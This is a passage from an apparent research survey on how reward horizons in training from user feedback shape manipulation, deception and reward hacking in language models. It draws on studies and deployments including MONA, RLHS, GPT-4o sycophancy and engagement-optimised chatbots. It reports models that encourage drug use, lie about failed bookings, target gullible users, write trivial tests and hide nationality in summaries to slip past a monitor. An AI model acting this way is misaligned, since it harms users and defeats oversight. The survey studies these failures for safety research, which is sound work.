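A simulator can also fail to show the harm that influence causes. In the clickbait example, a simulated user who never becomes disillusioned gives a reward of 3 for clickbait every time, compared with 2 for ordinary news, so even a very long rollout favours clickbait.

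In the design by Tennenholtz and colleagues, the state tracked at each turn could include trust or reliance, but estimating how these develop would require following the same people over time. WildChat's encrypted IP addresses might link some people's successive conversations, though addresses change and several people can share one. If a simulator did include reliance and the reward counted return visits, the model could learn to make users reliant so that they come back, a strategy it could not have found in the simpler simulator.

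## Experiments on manipulation, feedback timing and short-sighted training

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) built simulated users who give high ratings to some harmful replies, because a model can't learn to manipulate a user who can't be influenced. The models they trained learned to manipulate and deceive these users, even though the reward covered only one or two turns.

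### Manipulation under a short horizon

The experiments used four kinds of conversation.

| Setting | Situation | Model replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as drug use | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | The user asks for an opinion on a charged topic | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |
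| Booking help | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | 2 | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time | 2 | To leave out the risks |

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round of training, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated every reply from the user's point of view. The researchers added up the ratings within each conversation, then trained the model to be more likely to produce the replies in the top sixteenth of conversations and less likely to produce those in the bottom sixteenth. The next round began with the updated model.

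This method treats every reply in a selected conversation alike, so the first of two replies gets credit for the second reply's rating, and the rollout window is w = 1. In therapy talk and political questions, w = 0.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a simulated chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take a little heroin before a food critic's visit, and the model called it a great idea. The chef wanted encouragement and rewarded the model for it immediately. This kind of manipulation doesn't require a longer horizon, because the model doesn't have to give up any reward at the start.

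In action advice, the second turn does matter because the simulated user has a good experience after taking the harmful action and then tends to rate the model more highly. A first reply that persuades the user to act can therefore receive more reward. Williams and colleagues did not report this setting at w = 0, so their results don't show how much of the manipulation came from the second turn.

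### Targeting a small minority of users

Most people would not reward harmful advice, such as a therapist's recommendation to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, as few as 2 per cent of whom rewarded harmful replies. The model was given notes about each user's history and character. It learned to give harmful advice to the susceptible minority while treating the other users normally.

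They illustrate this with two versions of a user called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help him explore its causes. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance. In other tests, half of the users were susceptible, and nothing in the opening situation distinguished them from the rest. The results suggest that the model can then identify the kind of user from the second turn of the conversation.

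This targeting makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original model. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved scores on such tests but barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking help task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. After the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model suggested that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring.

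A longer horizon would probably help with the lie, because the traveller eventually finds out that they have no reservation. It might not help with the discouragement, because someone who never goes to the festival may never learn that the model talked them out of it because of a software error.

### Ratings given after the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether later feedback corrects this kind of deception. In their main task, a chatbot in an online shop helps a customer choose between three products. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and sometimes also wants the lowest price. Only the chatbot can see the full product details. Two other tasks, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course, work the same way.

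The customer's *true utility* depends on the purchase:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

Under *immediate feedback*, a language model playing the customer compares two chatbots right after talking to them. Under *partial hindsight*, it first chooses a product and learns whether that product meets the requirement. Under *oracle hindsight*, it receives complete information about the outcome. Liang and colleagues call training with either kind of hindsight *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS).

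The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71 per cent of them must have bought an unsuitable product, because that is the only outcome that scores below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features the products lacked. Partial hindsight made the average utility positive, and oracle hindsight aligned satisfaction with utility. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

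Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and they could keep or return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
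|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would not have noticed which chatbot was misleading people. The participants were real people, but their purchases were hypothetical and the chatbots' answers had been written in advance. The study therefore measures how people respond to learning the outcome of a purchase, rather than to living with the wrong television.

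### Keeping the reply out of the simulated outcome

A customer who immediately rates a chatbot has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's answer influences that guess. If the chatbot falsely says a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects a better picture and gives a higher rating.

RLHS replaces the guess with a simulated outcome. A language model acts as the *world model* and predicts what would happen after the purchase. Its prompt can leave out the conversation, so the chatbot still affects which television the customer buys but can't make a bad television look good in the simulation. If the prompt included the conversation and the world model's prediction relied on the false claim, it might simulate a delighted customer watching films in 8K, and training would again reward that claim.

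The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own underlying 7-billion-parameter model as the world model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Simulation errors unrelated to the chatbot's reply add noise but don't reward deception.

They also prove a bound on what a limited period of hindsight can miss. If the evaluator sees h further steps and the rewards per step differ by at most 1, the comparison between two policies is wrong by at most

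δʰ⁺¹/(1 − δ).

For δ = 0.9, this bound is 9 at h = 0 (ordinary RLHF), about 3.1 at h = 10 and about 0.13 at h = 40. The bound covers only consequences after the hindsight period, so it doesn't count errors in the simulation. It also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed, so it offers no guarantee if the chatbot changes them.

Partial hindsight is also limited because customers learn nothing about the products they didn't buy. In one example, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentions only the more expensive one. The customer buys it, finds that it has adjustable racks and has no reason to complain, unaware of having overpaid by $180.

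The shop experiment lengthens the reward horizon, but it also gives the evaluator more information. The television's resolution was already fixed when the chatbot replied, so an evaluator with the product details could have penalised the lie about 8K at w = 0. Hindsight is more clearly necessary when nobody can look up the outcome in advance, such as whether a course leads to a job.

### Asking people again two days later

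In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected delayed judgements from people using chatbots in everyday life. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts users to rate a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework. It then monitors their Gmail for a similarly worded message on the same topic, such as a booking confirmation, and prompts them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

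Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of these a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another had found a recipe useful until they tried to cook from it, although BITE had not recorded that conversation.

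The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities tested (p = 0.045). If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23 per cent chance of at least one result below the usual threshold of 0.05. The study is too small to show how often people change their minds, and the extension can't establish that anyone acted on the advice. The study does show that developers could collect such ratings without simulating the future.

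Gebreegziabher and colleagues distinguish this from multi-turn reinforcement learning, which usually extends the horizon over further turns of a conversation or simulation. BITE instead covers what happens after the user has left. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings. A reward based on them would include about two more days of consequences, but the conversation may have changed the person who gives the ratings.

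### Rewarding a forecast of the results

Unlike hindsight training, which extends the reward to later outcomes, myopic training leaves them out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind, to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Under MONA, the model receives credit for later outcomes only to the extent that an overseer predicts them.

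Training a single action works as follows:

1. The model takes an action a in state s.
2. The environment gives an immediate reward r(s, a), if there is one.
3. The overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task. This judgement becomes the approval A(s, a).
4. Training adjusts the action to increase r(s, a) + A(s, a). Whatever the model earns at later steps has no effect on the score of this action.

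In control terms, this is a prediction horizon of N = 1, with the overseer supplying the terminal value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the overseer's forecast equals the value of the next state under optimal behaviour. The equivalent result in control, stated for costs instead of rewards, is that a one-step horizon is enough when the terminal cost is exact. If the forecast equals the value under an expert's policy, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert, as in one round of rollout.

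Unlike a terminal value learned from past rewards, the overseer's forecast must not depend on the actual results of the model's actions. The model therefore gets no extra reward for a strategy that works for reasons the overseer can't foresee.

The spreadsheet example shows how this could separate help from influence. Overpromising has an immediate reward of 7, but an overseer who expects the fix to fail subtracts 5. Asking a clarifying question has no immediate reward, but the overseer's forecast adds 10. Fostering reliance has an immediate reward of −1, and the overseer adds nothing if they see no benefit in a dependent user. The clarifying question therefore scores highest without any simulation. If the overseer valued the return visits, fostering reliance would score highest, as it did when an accurate terminal value included them, so how well a one-step horizon protects the user depends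 on the overseer's standards.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the change with a *causal influence diagram*, which has arrows from each action to whatever it affects. A system has a *control incentive* over something if its action can raise the reward by affecting that thing. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while under MONA it has them only over the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. A model trained with MONA can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by setting up a later deception.

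### Three tests with the same rewards

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. Under ordinary training, rewards from later steps also counted towards earlier steps.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the whole problem. The score for the tests has a weight of 0.1, and the share of tests that the code passes has a weight of 1.

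Suppose the code passes 60 per cent of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set (these pass rates are invented). Both sets are correct, so each earns a reward of 0.1 for the first step. MONA counts only this reward when training the first step, so it does not favour either set. Ordinary training also counts the second step's reward, which brings the total to 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for the thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the trivial ones, so it favours the trivial tests.

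The experiment confirmed this. The model trained the ordinary way wrote simple tests and code that passed them but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less training reward but wrote better code. Both models tried the trivial strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

In the second setting, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

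Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It called a $5,000 loan relatively small for a Welsh applicant and significant for an otherwise identical English one. The monitor detected almost nothing, but the model's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers switched only the nationality. The switch did not affect the MONA model's accuracy, which was about as high as it could be without knowing the nationality.

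The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole for a reward of 1. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can push one box in front of the camera to block its view and then collect the reward twice. Each step without a reward carries a penalty of only 0.01, so blocking the camera earns more in total whenever the horizon is long enough to include the second reward.

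Here Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon gradually. With accurate approval, a one-step agent did the task as intended, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon let the agent perform well without cheating.

They also warn that a longer horizon doesn't always mean more reward. In a constructed three-step problem, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, the highest possible, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A myopic agent can also end up carrying out a long-term reward hack if the hack's first step happens to bring immediate reward.

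### When approval depends on results

The protection can disappear if the overseer bases approval on what happens next. In a second version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of a model made the decision after each summary, and the result of that decision determined the summary's approval. The model being trained received no reward for its own later decision, but it still learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary, because the frozen model used the hint to make more profitable decisions.

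Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by safety. In a method near the safe end, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what follows. In a method near the less safe end, the AI system finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer rewards the result. With a perfect simulator, this creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. CollabLLM's multiturn-aware reward is also near the less safe end.

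More skilled forecasters could also cause trouble. If the overseer opened a prediction market on the loan decisions, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so raise the summary's approval. A safe overseer has to judge whether an action is a good way to do the task, not whether it will score well.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts to the hindsight used in RLHS. They accept that hindsight can address sycophancy within a single reply, but argue that rewarding outcomes brings back reward hacking over several steps. The disagreement is partly due to differences between the two sets of tasks. Rewarding the outcome made the chatbot more honest in the shop, because the outcome measured what the customer wanted, but in the loan task it meant rewarding discrimination.

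### What short-sighted training gives up

By design, MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which expert players first took for a mistake. An overseer relying on human foresight would probably not have approved the move, so MONA would have been unlikely to teach it. This would be a pure loss in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is flawed, a move that no one understands could also be a way of exploiting the flaw.

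The researchers who proposed MONA did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They intended it for more capable systems whose reward hacking people might fail to notice.

The method also does not prevent hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophantic replies as another example.

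A practical system would probably need to learn its approval from examples. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid setting. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another how likely it was to belong to the camera trick, and the difference between the two predictions served as the approval.

| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
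|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original team's released results. Heath's own runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. With learned approval, the agent neither cheated nor did the task in about 88 per cent of cases, which Heath attributes to insufficient training. Because the agent had barely learned to push boxes, this run is a weak test of whether learned approval would prevent cheating.

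### How long-term incentives can survive myopic training

Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't always make a system short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, before developers commonly trained chat assistants with reinforcement learning. They studied systems that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its users more predictable. They call the incentive to do this *hidden* if the learning method would not lead the system to act on it, and *revealed* if it would.

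One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own past self. In an invented example, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 in the current round and raises it by 3 in the next. An agent that always cooperates then earns 2 per round after the first, while one that never cooperates earns nothing. At δ = 0, the agent should never cooperate, because only the current round's reward counts and cooperating lowers it.

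Simple learning algorithms behaved as expected. But some agents learned to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had cooperated earlier were already benefiting from it by the time they were compared, so selection favored long-term investment even though each copy trained only on its immediate reward. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed the test in some cases.

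In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so it could not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

The same could happen with a chat assistant. If a developer trains several versions at w = 0 and keeps the one whose users are most satisfied a month later, the selection has a one-month horizon.

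### Is the reward or the horizon to blame?

One could object that flawed rewards, not the horizon, cause the manipulation in these experiments. Williams and colleagues name imperfect feedback as the root cause of their results, and the therapy setting supports this explanation. The model learned to encourage drug use at w = 0 because the simulated users rewarded it, and better ratings would have removed the incentive without changing the horizon.

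To show that the horizon also matters, an experiment has to keep the flawed reward and change only the horizon. The table shows which experiments did this.

| Experiment | What varied | Horizon alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, main results | The share of susceptible users, and the safety measures | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Whether the evaluator saw the outcome | No, the evaluator also had more information |
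| Farquhar and colleagues, code and loans | Whether the second step's reward counted towards the first | Yes |
| Farquhar and colleagues, Camera Dropbox | The number of steps optimised | Yes |
| Krueger and colleagues | The learning method, including selection between copies | No |

In the code and loan experiments, the same flawed reward led to cheating at a horizon of two steps but not at one. Cheating required the flaw, since a complete check of the tests would have removed the benefit of writing trivial ones. It also required the longer horizon, because cheating increased the reward only at the second step. When a single reply is enough to exploit a flaw, as in therapy talk, shortening the horizon does not remove the incentive to exploit it.

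In the experiments that varied only the horizon, the model exploited a test checker, a monitor or a camera, and never had a user to persuade. Williams and colleagues came closest to varying only the horizon with a user to persuade when they extended their conversations with simulated users to as many as ten steps. They saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but they blame their optimisation method for this, because training was very unstable at that length. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve.

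## What deployed systems show about optimising for users' later behaviour

Companies that run chatbots can record how real users behave later, which most laboratory experiments cannot do. The signals these companies optimise range from a rating of one reply to a return visit the next day, and recommender systems have used signals measured over even longer periods.

### Ratings of single replies: the GPT-4o update

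On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several reward signals shape the model during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

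A calculation with invented numbers shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 10 per cent of the reward, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.62. At 25 per cent the two replies tie, and above that training favours the flattering reply, even though the primary signal still scores the frank one higher.

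People can rate a reply before they have acted on it, so a reward based on such ratings often has a very short horizon. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Its later account put more emphasis on the combination of changes to the model and on gaps in testing.

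None of OpenAI's tests before release specifically tracked sycophancy, and the results of its automated tests looked good. In an A/B test that measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. After two days of monitoring the release, including user feedback, the company was convinced that something was wrong.

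The usage patterns in the A/B test covered more than single replies, but they did not prevent the release either. Measuring long-term satisfaction could also fail to detect flattery, because someone who enjoys being flattered for a month may report being satisfied throughout.

### Ten minutes ahead: Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind these characters, developed from early 2024 to spring 2025 with the stated goal of increasing engagement.

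One signal that has been tried is p(continue), the probability that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. A classifier predicts it from the conversation so far and the reply, without simulating the next turn.

This probability is a rough estimate of value beyond the current turn. If it stayed at p after every reply, the user would send p/(1 − p) further messages on average, so raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 would more than double that number, from 4 to 9. But p(continue) does not reflect why the user sends another message, so it counts a user who writes back to correct a mistake as a success, but not one who leaves with a working spreadsheet.

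Nie and colleagues eventually kept this signal out of reinforcement learning. That stage optimises one reply to a fixed conversation history, so w = 0. Its reward comes mainly from a preference model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. The team used p(continue) and a similar prediction of thumbs-up reactions only to select training examples. Models wrote several replies to real users' messages, the two predictions helped rank the replies, and the team trained the new model to imitate the best ones.

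The team found four faults that made predictions of user behaviour unsafe to optimise directly:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions, the bias that the football request illustrates.
- Thumbs-up reactions clustered at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictor learned to reward flattery.
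- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role play and image generation. The predictor could score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
- The predictor gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

The first two faults come from crediting feedback to the wrong turn. A conversation-level reward could correct the bias against questions if it passed credit back to them, but it would still reward the flattery at the end.

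### What the week-long tests measured

Each public version went through a seven-day A/B test against the version then in use. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of evaluation periods in which a user was active. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The table gives the percentage changes.

| Version | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
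| Breadth | −0.4 | +1.7 | +2.1 | +4.5 | +0.05 | +2.1 | +8.8 | +0.4 |
| Depth | +3.5 | +1.4 | +3.8 | +18.2 | −2.9 | +19.4 | +11.2 | +5.0 |

The largest gains, 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth, came from different versions. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as successes, but only six improved on both measures. For four of those six, the confidence intervals for both measures exclude zero.

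Depth can also rise when people leave. Suppose 50 users send ten messages each and another 50 send two, for an average of six. If the lighter users all stop, the average rises to ten, although the total falls from 600 messages to 500. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

Version 12 failed because training had exploited errors in the reward model. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7 per cent on internal test conversations. The team then set an upper limit of 65 per cent for such win rates. Version 14 exceeded that limit, with 68.1 per cent on user conversations, and still produced the largest gain in breadth, so a gap between the two win rates may be a better warning than a high win rate alone.

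The tests also gave the development process a longer horizon than any single training step. For example, the team switched to a new reinforcement learning algorithm after it raised breadth by 1.5 per cent in an A/B test. In the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, this kind of selection could favour long-term strategies.

Meta's team monitored safety, unnecessary refusals, preachy replies, positive sentiment and how well characters followed their instructions. They list no measure of whether users were better off. If some users had become dependent on a character, their extra messages would have counted as an improvement in depth.

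### One day ahead: the mental health chatbot Ash

Slingshot AI optimises its mental health chatbot, Ash, for next-day retention, the share of users who come back the following day. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

In each cycle, AI agents look for recurring problems in recent conversations and write new versions of the prompt. Clinical experts review these before any user sees them, and up to three versions enter an A/B test lasting about 48 hours. The company then adopts the version with the largest gain in retention, provided it does no worse on automated checks for safety violations and sycophancy. If no version beats the current prompt, the company makes no change.

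Over eight cycles the measured gains compound to 29.4 per cent, but this figure is too high. The version with the best result in a noisy test has probably also had good luck. Zhu and colleagues therefore move each measured gain y towards the average for all versions tested, μ = 1.02 per cent:

adjusted gain = μ + b(y − μ), with b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here s is the test's standard error and τ = 1.88 is the estimated spread of true effects between versions, both in percentage points. In the first cycle, y was 5.91 and s was 5.00, so b is 0.12 and the adjusted gain is only 1.63 per cent. After this correction, the total is 13.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.4 to 22.7.

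In the fourth cycle, the sycophancy check excluded a version of the prompt that would have passed on retention alone. This version, which asked for brevity, had an acceptable retention result, but 13.8 per cent of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7 per cent under the existing prompt.

However, retention did not consistently favour telling people what they wanted to hear. A change labelled "Honest over agreeable" produced one of only two gains that were statistically convincing on their own, 5.1 per cent before adjustment and 2.6 per cent after. The final prompt also includes an instruction for Ash not to look for hidden emotions behind practical problems. Someone annoyed by a dog that urinates on the floor should get help with the dog, not a suggestion that they fear losing control of their life. In these cases, the changes that brought people back also look like better support.

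### Does coming back mean getting better?

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for using retention. The app records it automatically, whereas symptom questionnaires burden users and many people stop answering them. Another study of Ash found that depression scores improved more among people who used the app more. Finally, researchers can't measure long-term benefits unless enough people return. The team acknowledges that retention is only a proxy, and that the outcomes it cares about appear too slowly to guide each change.

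*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test of that proxy. The study followed 1,284 new users of Ash for four weeks. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10. Sleep quality and satisfaction with relationships also improved, and people left home on more days. Inflated self-perception, a possible effect of sycophancy, did not change.

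After allowing for starting scores, users who were active on more days had slightly better results, but the number of active days explained only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the remaining variation in these four outcomes. Users with ten more active days scored about 0.27 points higher on life satisfaction. The number of messages predicted none of the four outcomes, but it did predict how strongly users felt that they and Ash were working towards shared goals. Sending more messages was therefore more closely related to users' view of the chatbot than to their daily lives.

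This is weak support for the proxy. The study had no control group, and people often start using such an app when they feel unusually bad, so some would have improved anyway. Feeling better may also have led people to use the app more. The sample included only people who were still answering questions in the app after four weeks, so it left out many who gave up and many who recovered and no longer needed it. Two of the study's four authors work for Slingshot AI, and the other two disclose payments from it.

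*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning Among Users* (2026) found better health and work outcomes among active Ash users than among registered users who weren't active. Self-selection also limits this comparison, because people who are coping well may find it easier to keep using an app.

Return visits can also be a sign of continuing distress. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that people with more symptoms of depression used ChatGPT more late at night and returned to mental health topics in more months. The study did not find that ChatGPT was generally more sycophantic towards them. Their return visits may reflect useful support, an unsolved problem or both.

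Slingshot AI could test the proxy directly, because it already assigns prompts at random and has a four-week questionnaire. It would have to keep two groups on different prompts for a month and compare their answers. But its current tests last two days, and its policy is not to keep users on a prompt it strongly believes is worse.

### Longer signals in recommender systems

Recommender systems adopted delayed signals before chatbots did. YouTube began using watch time in its recommendations in 2012, because counting clicks rewarded videos with misleading titles. Unlike a click, watch time reflects what happens after the viewer starts the video. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The change also redefined success as time spent watching, and YouTube later added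 surveys because people do not value all of that time.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that estimated how each recommendation would affect viewers' future engagement as well as their immediate response. In a live experiment on YouTube, it produced more engagement than a recommender that considered only the immediate response. Both recommenders were optimised for engagement, so this comparison comes closer than the chatbot cases to showing the effect of the horizon. Because the experiment measured engagement, it can't show whether viewers were better off or whether their interests had changed.

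Researchers disagree about how much feeds change what people think. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile political content people saw on X for ten days. This shifted their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

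The two results are compatible. Replacing a whole ranking system changes many kinds of content at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed one kind of content that they expected to matter. Together, the experiments suggest that a feed can change attitudes within days. Neither varied the reward horizon, so they don't show that optimising for engagement over a longer period would change attitudes more.

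### How users rate conversations that influence them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. They call this risk *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

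The team then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. A developer who rewarded these ratings directly could therefore reinforce potentially disempowering behaviour, even with real users rather than the ones designed to be easy to manipulate in the laboratory studies.

When the conversation contained evidence that users had acted on the model's words, the share of positive ratings was well below average. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the share stayed above average when there was evidence that users had adopted false beliefs, as most of them still held those beliefs and had no reason to complain.

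A longer horizon would therefore help with only some of this influence. If the reward included users' later opinions, it would fall when they regretted a message, just as hindsight lowered ratings of the dishonest shopping chatbot, but it would not fall if they never discovered that a belief was false. The evidence that the reward would fall after regretted messages is weaker than it looks, because the system recognised many of the harmful actions by the regret users expressed, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

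Developers usually train on a preference model instead of raw ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested one. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a standard Anthropic preference model to pick the best. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as the sampled replies overall. This preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour, whereas the raw ratings would encourage it.

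The study also describes people who depended on Claude. Some asked it what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limits. In roughly a quarter of the conversations where the user relied heavily on Claude, the user seemed to have no working support from other people. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether Claude had made anyone more dependent over time, but a reward for return visits would give these users some of the highest scores either way.

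Randomised trials are better suited to measuring long-term effects. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 trials of sustained AI use. Neither found a lasting benefit to well-being, and one found that people readily followed the AI's personal advice.

### What developers say about engagement

Developers' stated aims differ widely. Nie and colleagues write that Meta's character models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". They present this as a feature of social chat, where no test can establish that a reply is correct. Zhu and colleagues defend using retention as a temporary substitute for health outcomes.

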